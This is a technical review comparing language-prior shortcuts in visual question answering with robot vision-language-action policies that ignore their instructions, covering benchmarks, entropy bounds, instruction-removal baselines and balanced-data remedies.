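# Language-prior bias in visual question answering and robot policies that ignore instructions

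## The two tasks and the input each model neglects

In visual question answering (VQA), a model answers a text question about an image. A vision-language-action (VLA) policy is a robot controller that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. In both fields, researchers have found models that rely largely on one of their two inputs. Many VQA models of the mid-2010s made little use of the image, and many robot policies of 2025 and 2026 make little use of the instruction.

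### Visual question answering, 2015 to 2018

*VQA* (Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, 2015) introduced one of the task's most widely used datasets. Crowd workers wrote three questions about each of 204,721 photographs from COCO, a public collection of everyday scenes. They were asked to stump an imaginary smart robot with questions that any person could answer by looking at the picture, but not without it. The questions range from "How many slices of pizza are there?" to "What is the mustache made of?". Ten other workers then answered each question.

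The answers turned out to be very short: 89% are a single word. That made automatic scoring possible. An answer earns

$$\text{accuracy} = \min\left(\frac{\text{number of people who gave that answer}}{3},\ 1\right),$$

so a reply that three of the ten people gave counts as fully correct, and one that a single person gave earns a third of a point.

It also meant that a model did not have to compose a sentence. Agrawal and colleagues had their models choose from the 1,000 most frequent answers, which cover about 83% of all the answers people gave. In their best model, a network trained to recognise objects turns the photograph into a list of 4,096 numbers, and a second network reads the question word by word and produces its own list. The model converts both lists to a length of 1,024 and multiplies them entry by entry. A classifier then assigns a probability to each of the 1,000 candidates,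 and the model answers with the most probable one. This model scored 58%, while people scored 83%. Later systems kept this general design. Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) tested three of them in *Making the V in VQA Matter*, while building the successor dataset VQA v2. Two chose among 1,000 answers and the third among 3,000.

In this design, the multiplication means that every image feature can change the answer, and how much each one does depends on the weights learned in training.

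### Vision-language-action policies

*Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kim, Finn and Liang, 2025) describes vision-language-action models (VLAs) as robot policies made by further training a pretrained vision-language model on robot data. The vision-language model, or backbone, is a large network that has already learned from images and text on the web. Researchers hope the robot will inherit the backbone's knowledge of objects and words, because a robot dataset alone is too small to teach what ketchup looks like in every kitchen.

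A typical policy works in a loop. In *π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024), the input at each step is two or three camera images, a language command and the robot's current joint angles. The output is an action chunk, a short sequence of future movements (50 steps in *π0*). The robot carries out some or all of the chunk and takes new pictures, and the policy computes the next chunk.

Policies differ mainly in the part that produces the actions. The original OpenVLA, a policy with 7 billion parameters, describes each movement with seven numbers: three for position, three for orientation and one for the gripper. It sorts each number into one of 256 bins and emits the bins one after another, as a language model emits words. This is slow, and two alternatives have become common. One is a small regression network on top of the backbone that outputs a whole chunk of continuous values in a single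 pass. The other is an action expert, a second and smaller transformer that starts from random noise and turns it into a movement by a procedure called flow matching. During training the expert learns a vector field $v$ that points from noise towards the demonstrated movement. At run time it follows that field in small steps,

$$A^{\tau+\delta} = A^{\tau} + \delta\, v(A^{\tau}, o),$$

where $o$ is everything the robot observes, the instruction included, and $\tau$ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (a finished chunk). Black and colleagues use ten steps. As *Pri4R* (2026) describes the arrangement, the expert's tokens can attend to every image and language token, while the image and language tokens cannot attend back. So the instruction does reach the part that decides, much as the image reaches the classifier in VQA.

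The training method is imitation learning, usually in its simplest form, behavioural cloning. A person steers the robot through a task by remote control, the system records what the cameras saw and what the person did, and the policy $\pi$ learns to reproduce the recorded action $a_t$ from the observation $o_t$ and the instruction $\ell$:

$$\min_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \mathcal{L}\big(\pi(o_t, \ell),\, a_t\big)\right].$$

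The loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures the gap between the predicted and the recorded action. In the regression version, it is the average absolute difference. The policy is usually trained twice, first on a broad collection of robot data (about a million recorded episodes for OpenVLA, about 10,000 hours for π0) and then on a much smaller set for the specific robot and tasks. Kim and colleagues, for example, taught a two-armed robot to fold a pair of shorts from only 20 demonstrations.

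Four policies come up repeatedly in the research on ignored instructions:

- OpenVLA-OFT is OpenVLA with the regression head and a faster fine-tuning recipe, from Kim and colleagues.
- π0, from the company Physical Intelligence, joins a 3-billion-parameter backbone called PaliGemma to an action expert of 300 million parameters.
- π0.5 builds on π0 and keeps the PaliGemma backbone and the flow-matching expert; *π0.5* (2025) presents it as a model for "open-world generalization".
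- SmolVLA, also from 2025, is a model for "affordable and efficient robotics", to go by the title under which *MambaAct* (2026) cites it.

Kim and colleagues already reported this fault in the paper that introduced OpenVLA-OFT. They gave their two-armed robot tasks with three possible targets, such as scooping raisins, pretzels or a nut mix into a bowl, and found that policies could rely on accidental patterns in the camera images and ignore the command. To fix this, they added a module called FiLM, which uses the instruction to rescale the image features inside the vision network. Without FiLM, the robot went for the named target 33% of the time on both tasks, the rate expected from choosing at random, though they ran only 12 trials on one task and 24 on the other. They used FiLM only on this physical robot, not in the version of OpenVLA-OFT they tested in simulation.

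### LIBERO and its four suites

Most of the simulated evidence comes from LIBERO, a benchmark in which a single robot arm handles household objects on a table or in a kitchen. *LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) originally introduced the benchmark to study how a robot keeps old skills while it learns new ones. It has 130 tasks, each with a written instruction, 50 human demonstrations and a goal that the simulator can check automatically, such as the bowl being in the top drawer with the drawer open. VLA researchers generally use four suites of ten tasks.

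In LIBERO-Spatial, every task is to put a bowl on a plate. The table holds two identical bowls, and the instruction identifies the right one by its position. In LIBERO-Object, every task is to move one grocery item, a different one each time. *TGRPO* (2025) lists instructions such as "pick up the alphabet soup and place it in the basket", with cream cheese, ketchup, butter and milk among the other items. LIBERO-Goal keeps the same objects in the same places and changes only what the robot should do with them. LIBERO-Long consists of ten longer tasks from a set of 100 with varied objects and motions.

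In three of the four suites, the scene is nearly enough to identify the task, although all four nominally require the instruction. In Spatial, the robot must take one of two identical bowls, but each task has its own layout, so a policy that recognises the layout can recall which bowl the demonstrator took. *LangForce* (Lian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that each visual scene in Spatial, Object and Long corresponds to a single task. In Goal, however, the same scene with bowls, a stove and a drawer is used for both "put bowl in drawer" and "put bowl on stove", so a policy cannot identify the task from the scene alone.

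An experiment in the original LIBERO paper suggested that the wording of instructions mattered little. Liu and colleagues replaced the encoded instruction with the encoding of a bare label such as "Task 5" and trained the same learner on LIBERO-Long. On their measure of how well it learned new tasks, it scored 0.50 with the label and 0.48 with the real instruction in the same encoder, a difference well within the noise. They attributed this to the sentences serving only to tell the tasks apart. Because these were small policies from 2023 without a pretrained vision-language backbone, the result is better evidence about the benchmark than about current VLAs. If a label works as well as a sentence, training on the benchmark does little to make a policy learn what the sentence means.

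This matters when interpreting high scores on LIBERO. OpenVLA-OFT averages 97.1% over the four suites, π0.5 96.9% and π0 94.2%, but all three were tested with the instruction present and on tasks from the training demonstrations.

### Priors and shortcuts

A prior here is the distribution of outputs predicted from one input alone. In VQA, the language prior is the distribution of answers given only the question text. Goyal and colleagues found that "tennis" was the correct answer to 41% of the questions beginning "What sport is", and "2" to 39% of those beginning "How many". For robots, the corresponding prior is the distribution of actions $a$ given only the scene $v$. Lian and colleagues call this a vision-only prior and write it as $p(a \mid v)$.

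A prior can be useful. Someone who glimpses a banana in bad light can reasonably guess that it is yellow. Problems arise when a model learns a shortcut, which is a correlation in the training data that it uses instead of the rule it should have learned. A shortcut fails when the correlation no longer holds. In an example from Agrawal and colleagues, a model can answer "yellow" to "What color is the banana?" without using the image. Lian and colleagues describe a similar problem in robots. If every training scene with a cabinet comes with the instruction to open it, the policy can learn to open cabinets regardless of the instruction. Robotics papers call this a vision shortcut or visual shortcut. This report calls it a scene shortcut because the policy acts on the task that the scene suggests.

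A shortcut causes errors only on some tests. An in-distribution test draws its cases from the same mix as the training data, such as more yellow bananas or more cabinets to open. The shortcut gives the right output on these cases, so a high score can't be taken as evidence of real competence. The shortcut fails when an out-of-distribution test departs from that mix, for example with a green banana, or with the familiar cabinet and an instruction to put a bowl on top of it.

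The second term is broad. Lian and colleagues use it for simulated scenes that look unlike the real footage their policy trained on, which are a hard test of vision as well as language. The banana and cabinet examples need a narrower term. This report uses "shifted test" for a test in which the correlation between one input and the correct output differs from that in training. The images and words can all be familiar as long as the pairing is new. VQA-CP is a shifted test for questions, and LIBERO-CF is one for robot instructions.

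The two cases line up as follows. The question is to the answer as the scene is to the action.

| | VQA model | VLA policy |
|---|---|---|
| Input it relies on | The question | The camera image of the scene |
| Input it neglects | The image | The instruction |
| Output | One of about 1,000 answers | A chunk of robot movements |
| Prior | Answers likely for this question | Actions likely in this scene |
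| Everyday shortcut | Banana, so "yellow" | Cabinet, so open it |
| Case that breaks it | A green banana | The same cabinet, another instruction |

The analogy between the two problems is imperfect. A VQA model can produce a sensible answer without an image, whereas a robot that ignores its instruction still needs its cameras to find the cabinet handle, so it typically fails by performing the wrong task competently. A VQA model also answers once, while a policy acts many times in an episode, and the instruction may matter at only a few of those moments. Kim and colleagues point to the moment after the robot grasps the spoon, when it must choose which ingredient to scoop. Some policies also have the opposite fault, an instruction shortcut, in which the policy responds to the words by repeating a location or movement from training, regardless of what the image now shows.

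Roboticists have drawn this comparison too. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, the study that introduced LIBERO-CF, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) attribute robot policies' neglect of instructions to modality imbalance, the tendency of a model with several kinds of input to lean on one of them. They write that researchers have studied this imbalance widely in VQA and in multimodal language models, but that it "remains underexplored" in VLAs. Of the seven works they cite for this, only *Counterfactual VQA* (Niu and colleagues, 2021), on language bias in question answering, has VQA in its title. They cite the seven as background and do not compare the two problems part by part.

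## Why training permits the shortcut, and how a single-input baseline reveals it

In the original VQA dataset, the first few words of a question often narrow the answer to one or two candidates. "Tennis" is the answer to 41% of questions beginning "What sport is", and this is a fairly mild case. Goyal and colleagues found that the answer is "yes" for 98% of questions beginning "Is there a clock" and "no" for 69% of those beginning "Is the man standing". A program that answers "yes" to every question beginning "Do you see a" is correct 87% of the time on those questions, without using the rest of the question or the image.

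The shortcut exists partly because of how people wrote the questions. Crowd workers could see the photograph as they wrote, which introduced a "visual priming bias". Goyal and colleagues credit Zhang and colleagues, who had studied yes/no questions about clipart scenes, with pointing out this bias. Somebody looking at a beach has no reason to ask whether there is a clock tower. People therefore ask that question almost only about photographs of clock towers, so the fact that someone asked it is evidence for "yes". A single question about a clock tower still seems to require the picture, because the pattern appears only across the thousands of questions a model trains on.

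Other regularities come from the world. Most bananas are yellow, and Goyal and colleagues suspect that the right answer to "is the woman flying?" may be "no" for every photograph in COCO. A different collection procedure could remove the priming bias, but most bananas would still be yellow. Training doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of regularity, because using either one lowers the error.

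Evening out the answers over the whole dataset would not solve the problem. Suppose a dataset had exactly as many "yes" as "no" answers, but every clock question had the answer "yes" and every question about a standing man had the answer "no". A model with no access to the images could still get all of them right. Goyal and colleagues argue that what matters is the uncertainty about the answer once the question is known. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy,

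$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of each outcome and the result is in bits. An evenly split yes/no question has an entropy of 1 bit. If "yes" and "no" are the only answers, the "Is there a clock" questions have 0.14 bits and the "Is the man standing" questions 0.89 bits. The image can't contribute more than that, because there is nothing further to find out.

### How much an instruction can add

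Robot data has a similar leak, but through the scene instead of the question. Lian and colleagues write that most robot datasets come from operators who perform one task repeatedly in a fixed scene, so the scene gives the task away. This resembles the priming bias in VQA, where people looked at a picture and wrote a question to suit it, though Lian and colleagues don't make the comparison. In both cases, much of the correlation comes from how people collected the data.

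Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify*, give the fullest derivation of what this does to training. With $a$ for the action, $v$ for the image and $\ell$ for the instruction, they start from

$$I(a;\ell \mid v) = H(a \mid v) - H(a \mid v, \ell).$$

$H(a \mid v)$ is the uncertainty about the demonstrator's next action given only the image. $H(a \mid v, \ell)$ is the uncertainty given both the image and the instruction. It is usually above zero, since people reach for the same can in slightly different ways. Their difference, $I(a;\ell \mid v)$, is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much the instruction improves a prediction of the action from the image alone.

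Mutual information is symmetric, so the same quantity is also the amount that the action reveals about the instruction:

$$I(a;\ell \mid v) = H(\ell \mid v) - H(\ell \mid v, a) \le H(\ell \mid v).$$

Here $H(\ell \mid v)$ is the uncertainty about the instruction given the image, and $H(\ell \mid v, a)$ is the uncertainty that remains once the action is also known. A dataset contains a finite number of distinct sentences, so this remainder can't be negative, and dropping it gives the bound. If the image determines the instruction, the instruction doesn't help predict the action.

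A physical-robot experiment by Fang and colleagues supplies numbers for an example. One of their scenes contains cans of Coke, Sprite and Fanta, which have the same shape. They recorded 20 demonstrations of picking up the Coke and one each of picking up the Sprite and the Fanta. Before the arm moves, suppose that the image gives no clue as to which can the person is about to take. The uncertainty about the instruction is then

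$$H(\ell \mid v) = \tfrac{20}{22}\log_2 \tfrac{22}{20} + 2 \cdot \tfrac{1}{22}\log_2 22 \approx 0.125 + 0.405 = 0.53 \text{ bits}.$$

If the three drinks had equal numbers of demonstrations, the entropy of the requested drink would be $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits, about three times its value in this training set. A policy that always reaches for the Coke picks the demonstrated can in 20 of the 22 training episodes, or 91%. If a user then asks for the three drinks equally often, the same policy is right a third of the time.

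This calculation applies to the start of an episode. Once the arm is moving toward the Sprite, the image shows which task it is doing. Xu and colleagues note that demonstrations of different tasks rarely share similar-looking frames, so the average uncertainty over a whole demonstration is lower still. If only the first tenth of the frames were ambiguous, the average in the can example would fall to 0.053 bits, and even with balanced demonstrations it would be only 0.158 bits. A policy that learns from every frame therefore gets most of its training signal from frames where it doesn't need the instruction.

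Xu and colleagues also stress that a demonstration with $T$ frames has $T$ images and $T$ actions but only one instruction, so the images are far more varied than the language. This imbalance alone is not enough to produce the shortcut, because the bound depends on whether the scene predicts the instruction. If a thousand frames from Coke demonstrations looked just like a thousand frames from Sprite demonstrations, nobody could infer the instruction from the image, however many images there were per instruction.

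The same identity applies to VQA, but there the small term is the uncertainty about the answer, which limits how much the image can add. The uncertainty about the image, the neglected input, is large and sets no useful limit, because photographs vary widely even when they share a question. For robots, the neglected input is the instruction, which is itself predictable, so a dataset can have varied actions and still give a policy almost no incentive to use the instruction.

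### From a weak incentive to an ignored instruction

Suppose that the image leaves at most a small amount of uncertainty $\varepsilon$ about the instruction. Xu and colleagues then compare the lowest loss that a full policy can reach with the lowest loss that a vision-only policy can reach:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{full}} \le \mathcal{L}_{\text{vision}} \le \mathcal{L}_{\text{full}} + \varepsilon.$$

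The vision-only policy is nearly as good on the training data. This step is valid when the policy's loss is the negative log-probability of the demonstrated action. Many current policies minimise an absolute or squared error instead, and for them the inequality is a guide but is not guaranteed to hold.

Even when a policy that ignores the instruction does nearly as well, the full policy still has the lower loss whenever the instruction adds any information. In the can example, a policy that ignores the instruction and matches its probabilities to the training data has an extra loss of 0.14 bits on each Coke demonstration and 4.46 bits on each of the other two. A large enough network that trains for long enough can remove this extra loss, but only by using the instruction or memorising some accidental detail of those two recordings. The bound therefore shows only that using the instruction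 reduces the loss by a small amount. Concluding that the policy ignores the instruction requires a further assumption about which of two almost equally good solutions training will find.

Lian and colleagues omit that assumption and make the strongest claim. They argue that when the scene determines the instruction, the mutual information is zero, "theoretically preventing" the model from learning any dependency of the action on the instruction beyond what the image already captures. This seems too strong, because the mutual information in the bound is a property of the data, not of the network. If a cabinet always comes with "open the cabinet", a policy that follows the instruction and one that ignores it produce the same actions on every training example, so both fit the data. Which one training produces depends on the architecture, the pretraining and the optimiser.

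They also put the argument in the form of Bayes' rule:

$$\pi(a \mid v, \ell) = p(a \mid v) \cdot \frac{p(\ell \mid v, a)}{p(\ell \mid v)}.$$

By Bayes' rule, $p(a \mid v, \ell) = p(\ell \mid v, a)\,p(a \mid v) / p(\ell \mid v)$. The argument is that when the scene predicts the instruction, $p(\ell \mid v, a)$ is about the same as $p(\ell \mid v)$, so the two cancel and leave the vision-only prior $p(a \mid v)$. This approximation works for the usual instruction but fails for a rare one. In the can example, the Sprite instruction and the movement towards the Sprite each have a probability of 1/22, and anyone who sees that movement can be certain of the instruction. The formula gives $\frac{1}{22} \times 1 \div \frac{1}{22} = 1$, so an ideal policy always reaches for the Sprite when told to. But the shortcut causes failures on counterfactual instructions, and for an instruction that never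 occurred in the scene, the numerator and denominator are both zero, so the formula is undefined.

Xu and colleagues state the missing assumption in only one sentence of their 2025 paper. They write that a vision-only policy is "simpler" because it leaves out an input, and that the resulting shortcut "causes" the trained model to be vision-only. It's plausible that training favours simple solutions, but the derivation doesn't show it. It is also unclear that ignoring language is simpler for a network whose backbone was already pretrained on a large amount of text.

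*APT* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) later repeats the derivation almost line by line but changes this last step, stating that gradient descent is "biased toward" the vision-only solution when the action expert starts from random weights. This claim is more modest and more useful, because it predicts that different initial weights should change the outcome.

Xu and colleagues report some evidence for that prediction in *APT*. In a simulated pick-and-place benchmark, they first trained the action expert on images and actions alone, then added language. Success with unseen objects was 84%, against 56% for the same design without the first stage, so the starting point seems to matter. However, the first stage deliberately produces a vision-only policy, which makes it hard to believe that training gets stuck just because it is close to the vision-only solution. Their other explanation is that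 a randomly initialised expert sends noisy gradients into the backbone and damages its language understanding. This can't be the full explanation either, since blocking those gradients without the first stage gave only 58%.

Fang and colleagues are the most cautious of the four. They write that scarce demonstrations are "potentially biasing" a policy away from the rarer instructions. They also suggest a possible cause inside the network. An instruction takes up dozens of tokens while the images take up hundreds or thousands, so the text may have little influence. They don't vary the number of tokens to test this.

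All of these arguments assume that the scene nearly determines the instruction, which is hard to measure directly. Lian and colleagues tried to estimate $H(\ell \mid v)$ on 40,000 LIBERO-Goal samples by measuring how well a policy's backbone predicted the true instruction from the image. Their standard policy had a loss of 8.51 nats per token (a nat is about 1.44 bits), roughly the loss of a guess among 5,000 equally likely tokens. But LIBERO-Goal has only ten instructions, so the true uncertainty can't exceed $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$ nats for the entire sentence. A prediction loss is only an upper bound on entropy, and here it mostly reflects how poorly the backbone predicts text after robot training. A more practical way to find out how much can be predicted from one input is to train a model on that input alone and test it.

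### Question-only models

In VQA, the single-input baseline is a model that receives the question but not the image. Goyal and colleagues built one similar in architecture to the multiplication model released with the original VQA dataset. The scores below are for models trained and tested on that dataset.

| Model | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 27.38 |
| Question only | 48.21 |
| Question and image, multiplied | 54.40 |
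| Hierarchical co-attention | 57.09 |
| Multimodal compact bilinear pooling | 60.36 |

The closest comparison is between the question-only model and the multiplication model, which adds the image and scores about 6 points higher. The best model scores about 12 points higher than the question-only model, but it also had a stronger image network and could choose among more answers.

The question-only model's 48% shows that at least that much of the score on this dataset is available without an image, and a better question-only model might get more. It doesn't show that the multiplication model gets 48 of its 54 points from the question alone. The two models may answer different questions correctly, and a model with both inputs can use the picture to reach an answer it could have guessed.

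A small gap can also mean that the full model is bad at vision. Goyal and colleagues broke down the scores on VQA v2 by answer type. On yes/no questions, the question-only model scored 67.01% and the multiplication model 73.46%, while always answering "yes" gave 61.20%. On questions with other answers, such as colours and objects, the image raised the score from 27.37% to 41.83%. On questions with numerical answers, it raised the score only from 31.55% to 35.18%. Both of those scores are low, so the gap isn't small because numerical answers are easy to guess. The model appears to have been poor at counting.

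In embodied question answering (EmbodiedQA), a task closer to robotics, an agent must move through a virtual environment to find an object and then answer a question about it. *Blindfold Baselines for Embodied QA* (2018) tested simple models that were given only the question and found that they largely outperformed or came close to existing methods. The paper concluded that existing models could not convincingly use what the agent saw to answer questions, though they had some ability to navigate towards the right object.

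In *Revisiting EmbodiedQA* (2019), the blindfold model, which treats the question as an unordered bag of words, had the best answer accuracy of all the methods compared, but its navigation was no better than random. The paper takes the other agents' much better navigation as a reason to trust their answers, but that doesn't quite follow, because an agent can walk to the right sofa and then name its colour from the question alone.

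A manipulation policy also needs camera images to work, so the informative baseline for a robot keeps the images and removes the instruction. Lian et al. and Fang et al. both run such baselines, though neither paper cites the work on EmbodiedQA.

### Robot policies without an instruction

Lian and colleagues train a separate policy that never receives an instruction. Fang and colleagues test the official versions of policies trained with instructions, and remove the instruction only for the test. The success rates on LIBERO, in percent, are as follows.

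| Policy | Instruction | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-GR00T | Present | 97.8 | 98.8 | 97.4 | 92.0 | 96.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-GR00T | Absent in training and test | 90.2 | 99.6 | 9.8 | 86.0 | 71.4 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Present | 97.6 | 98.4 | 97.9 | 94.5 | 97.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Removed for the test | 83.2 | 98.2 | 10.0 | 85.0 | 69.1 |
| π0 | Present | 96.8 | 98.8 | 95.8 | 85.2 | 94.2 |
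| π0 | Removed for the test | 28.0 | 26.8 | 3.4 | 15.6 | 18.5 |
| π0.5 | Present | 98.8 | 98.2 | 98.0 | 92.4 | 96.9 |
| π0.5 | Removed for the test | 68.2 | 56.6 | 10.2 | 71.6 | 51.7 |

#### Training without language

Lian and colleagues ran three pilot experiments of this kind to motivate LangForce, their method for training policies to use the instruction. The policy combines a 4-billion-parameter vision-language model, Qwen3-VL, with an action expert in the style of NVIDIA's GR00T robot models.

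On LIBERO, the policy without language comes within 8 points of the normal version's success rate in Spatial and Long, and matches it in Object. In Goal, it falls to 9.8%. The ten Goal tasks share one scene, so a policy that completes one task per episode without knowing which one the user wants would succeed about 10% of the time. The 71.4% average therefore combines Goal with three suites in which the policy can infer the task from the scene.

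The second pilot used RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen environment, with 24 tabletop tasks for a humanoid robot. The policy without language succeeded in 44.6% of trials and the normal version in 47.8%. With 50 trials per task, or 1,200 per policy, the 3.2-point difference has a standard error of about 2 points, so it is barely distinguishable from noise.

The results vary much more across individual tasks. The policy without language did better on 10 of the 24 tasks, including one in which the robot puts a bottle in a cabinet and closes it (70% against 46%). It did much worse at moving an object from a plate to a bowl, succeeding in 26% of trials against 60% for the normal version. Each task had only fifty trials, but a difference of 34 points is too large to attribute to chance. An average over 24 tasks can hide the ones where the instruction matters. Both policies also fail more than half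 the time overall, which suggests that many failures come from handling the objects and would occur with or without an instruction.

For the third pilot, Lian and colleagues trained on BridgeDataV2 and Fractal, two varied collections of real robot footage, and tested in SimplerEnv, a simulator whose images look different from that footage. The final training loss was 0.13 without language and 0.08 with it. They call these losses comparable and infer that a policy can find visual shortcuts even in diverse data. "Comparable" is generous, since the loss was about 60% higher without language.

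In SimplerEnv, the policy without language almost never succeeded, and Lian and colleagues treat this as their key evidence for the vision shortcut. It shows that a policy can fit its training data fairly well from images alone and then fail elsewhere. But the normal version of the same policy, trained on the same two collections, succeeds 55.2% of the time in SimplerEnv. If ordinary training had reduced that policy to a vision-only one, it should have failed there too. The pilot is evidence against the paper's broader claim that models "degenerate into vision-only policies", at least for this policy and these four tasks. The Goal results support the same conclusion, with the normal version succeeding 97.4% of the time and the version without language 9.8%.

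A single-input baseline measures how well a policy can do on a benchmark from one input alone. Because a policy without language scores 99.6% on LIBERO-Object, the benchmark can't be used to test whether a policy follows instructions. The score also doesn't show what a policy with access to instructions has learned to do with them, because the baseline is a different network that never received any.

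#### Removing the instruction at test time

Fang and colleagues test policies that people actually use, and conclude that all three "retain high performance" without language. That description fits OpenVLA-OFT, which keeps an average of 69.1%, and to a lesser extent π0.5, at 51.7%. It is hard to apply to π0, which falls from 94.2% to 18.5%.

π0's score on LIBERO-Object drops from 98.8% to 26.8% when the instruction is empty, but this drop is difficult to interpret. The policy of Lian and colleagues scored 99.6% there without any instruction, so the image contains everything needed to identify the task, and a lack of information can't explain the failure. A more likely explanation is that π0 always received an instruction during its LIBERO training, so an empty one is unfamiliar to it. The missing text may disturb the network as a blacked-out camera would, whether or not the policy had been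 using the meaning of the words.

Even so, the result counts against the claim that data like this prevents a policy from depending on language. The scene determines the task in LIBERO-Object, but π0's actions still depend heavily on whether there is any text. An empty instruction tests only whether the presence of text matters, so the result doesn't show whether the actions depend on its meaning.

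A high score without the instruction does not show that a policy ignores language everywhere. OpenVLA-OFT scores 98.4% in LIBERO-Object with the instruction and 98.2% without it. In LIBERO-Goal, the same trained network drops from 97.9% to 10.0%, so it clearly uses the instruction there. The policy uses the words in scenes where training required them and can do without them elsewhere.

Fang and colleagues also recorded where the π0.5 policy closed its gripper across 50 trials of pick-and-place tasks. The grasps clustered tightly around the object from the training task when the policy received the familiar instruction, and most were still around that object when it received no instruction. This is direct evidence of a learned default. Grasp locations support the idea of a vision-only prior better than a success rate does, because they show what the robot reached for even when the attempt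 failed.

They suggest that policies rely on the scene to different degrees, OpenVLA-OFT more than π0.5, and that architecture, training strategy and action representation all play a part. The three policies differ in all of these respects, so the table can't show how much each one contributes. Nor does it show what OpenVLA-OFT would do in a LIBERO-Object scene if asked for a different item from the usual one. With the instruction removed, nothing conflicts with the scene, so a policy that relies on the scene only when it has no instruction would score as well as one that always ignores instructions.

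## Balanced data: the same input with different correct outputs

If a model can do well on the training data by using a shortcut, one remedy is to change the data. A balanced pair is two training examples that share one input but differ in the other input and in the correct output. In VQA, the shared input is the question. For example, "What color is the banana?" appears once with a yellow banana and once with a green one. A model that ignores the image gives the same answer both times, so it gets at least one wrong. For robots, the shared input is the scene, and the pair has two instructions, each with its own demonstrated movement.

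### How VQA v2 found its second images

Zhang and colleagues had already built such pairs for yes/no questions about clipart scenes. A clipart scene is made of movable pieces, so they could ask people to alter it until the answer changed. Goyal and colleagues wanted pairs for every kind of question and for real photographs. Their workers could not edit photographs as precisely, so they searched for the second image among the photographs already in COCO.

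For each question, a worker saw the original answer and the 24 photographs most similar to the original one. Two photographs counted as similar if VGGNet, an object-recognition network, produced lists of numbers for them that were a small distance apart. The worker had to pick a photograph for which the question still made sense but the answer was different. For example, "What is the woman doing?" needs another photograph with a woman in it. Ten other workers then answered the question for the new photograph, and their most common reply became its answer.

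This produced about 479,000 partner photographs. For another 135,000 questions, or 22%, workers found no suitable partner among the 24. In about 9% of cases, the ten new workers gave the original answer, so those pairs weren't balanced.

The 22% of original questions without a partner are not a random sample. Sometimes the object was small, and the similar photographs didn't contain it. In other cases the answer hardly ever varies, as with the color of bananas. Some of the strongest priors were therefore the hardest to balance, and the questions with those priors stayed in the dataset. Roughly one in eight of VQA v2's about 1.1 million question-image pairs is an original question without a partner.

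Balancing the answers to each question makes them harder to predict from the question alone, whereas balancing only the total number of "yes" and "no" answers would not. Goyal and colleagues measured the entropy of the answers within each question type, such as questions beginning "What sport is", and found that the average across types rose by 56% after balancing. Among the answers to "What sport is" questions, "baseball" slightly overtook "tennis", and "frisbee", "skiing" and "surfing" became more common. Because question types are based only on opening words, the answer can still be more predictable from the full question than this measure indicates.

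### The effect of balance and the effect of more data

VQA v2 is almost twice as large as the original dataset, so a model trained on it may improve only because of the extra examples. To separate the effect of balance from the effect of size, Goyal and colleagues also trained on a balanced set of about the original size. The scores are accuracies in percent.

| Model | Trained and tested on original | Trained on original, tested on balanced | Trained on balanced, original size | Trained on all balanced data |
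|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 48.21 | 41.40 | 41.47 | 43.01 |
| Question and image, multiplied | 54.40 | 47.56 | 49.23 | 51.62 |
| Hierarchical co-attention | 57.09 | 50.31 | 51.88 | 54.57 |
| Multimodal compact bilinear pooling (MCB) | 60.36 | 54.22 | 56.08 | 59.14 |

The last three columns all use the balanced test set. Switching to it lowered every model's score by between 6 and 7 points, which Goyal and colleagues attribute to the language biases that the models had learned. The new photographs are also deliberately harder to tell apart, and the multiplication and co-attention models took their image features from VGGNet, the same network used to identify the photographs as similar. But harder images can't fully explain the drop, because MCB used a different and stronger image network and still lost 6.1 points, and the question-only model, which receives no photographs, lost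 6.8.

Balancing the training data without changing its size raised MCB's accuracy by 1.86 points (54.22 to 56.08), and doubling the balanced data added another 3.06. The question-only model, which sees no images, gained just 0.07 points from balancing but 1.54 from the extra data, about half of what MCB gained from it. Balancing therefore widened MCB's lead over the question-only model slightly more than doubling the data did (1.8 points against 1.5), even though doubling the data raised MCB's own accuracy more.

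Balancing the data didn't help equally with all types of question. MCB improved by 4.5 points on yes/no questions and 3.1 on questions about numbers. On other questions, such as those about colours and objects, balancing alone lowered its score by half a point, and it improved only with the additional data.

The pairs also allow a stricter score, which counts a pair as solved only if the model answers correctly for both photographs. After training on the original data, the co-attention model solved 13.5% of pairs and gave the same answer to both photographs in 59.9%. After training on balanced data, it solved 17.7% and repeated its answer in 49.4%. Balanced training therefore made the model more responsive to the image, but in nearly half of all pairs it still gave the same answer for two photographs to which people had mostly given different answers.

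### Counterexamples without new photographs

At ten answers for each partner photograph, VQA v2 needed almost 4.8 million new answers. Zhu, Mao and colleagues (2020), in *Overcoming Language Priors with Self-supervised Learning for Visual Question Answering*, avoided this cost by making mismatched examples automatically. They kept a question, replaced its photograph with a random one, and added a term to the training loss:

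$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{vqa}} + \alpha \cdot \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} P(A_i \mid Q_i, I_i').$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{vqa}}$ is the ordinary loss on the correctly matched examples, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the new term. $A_i$ is the correct answer for the original photograph and $I_i'$ is the random replacement, so the new term is the average probability that the model still assigns to the old answer after the swap. If the model assigns a high probability to "green" when asked the color of the grass in a picture of a bathroom, it is relying on the question, and the term is large.

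Zhu and colleagues tested this on VQA-CP v2, which rearranges VQA v2 so that the answers to each type of question are distributed differently in the training and test sets. Their model scored 57.59%. The best earlier method in their comparison scored 49.50% and required people to explain which objects in each image mattered.

A mismatched example takes less work to make than a balanced pair but contains less information, because it has no correct answer. A model can learn from it to be less sure of "green", but not to recognise brown grass. The method also assumes that a random photograph almost never fits the question. That is reasonable for "What color is the fire hydrant?" but not for "Is it daytime?", which can be answered from most photographs, often with the same answer as before. In those cases the added term lowers the probability of a correct answer.

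### One scene with several instructions

LIBERO-Goal already has several instructions for one scene, and a policy without language succeeded in only 9.8% of trials there. Most robot data lack this variety, so researchers have tried adding the missing tasks.

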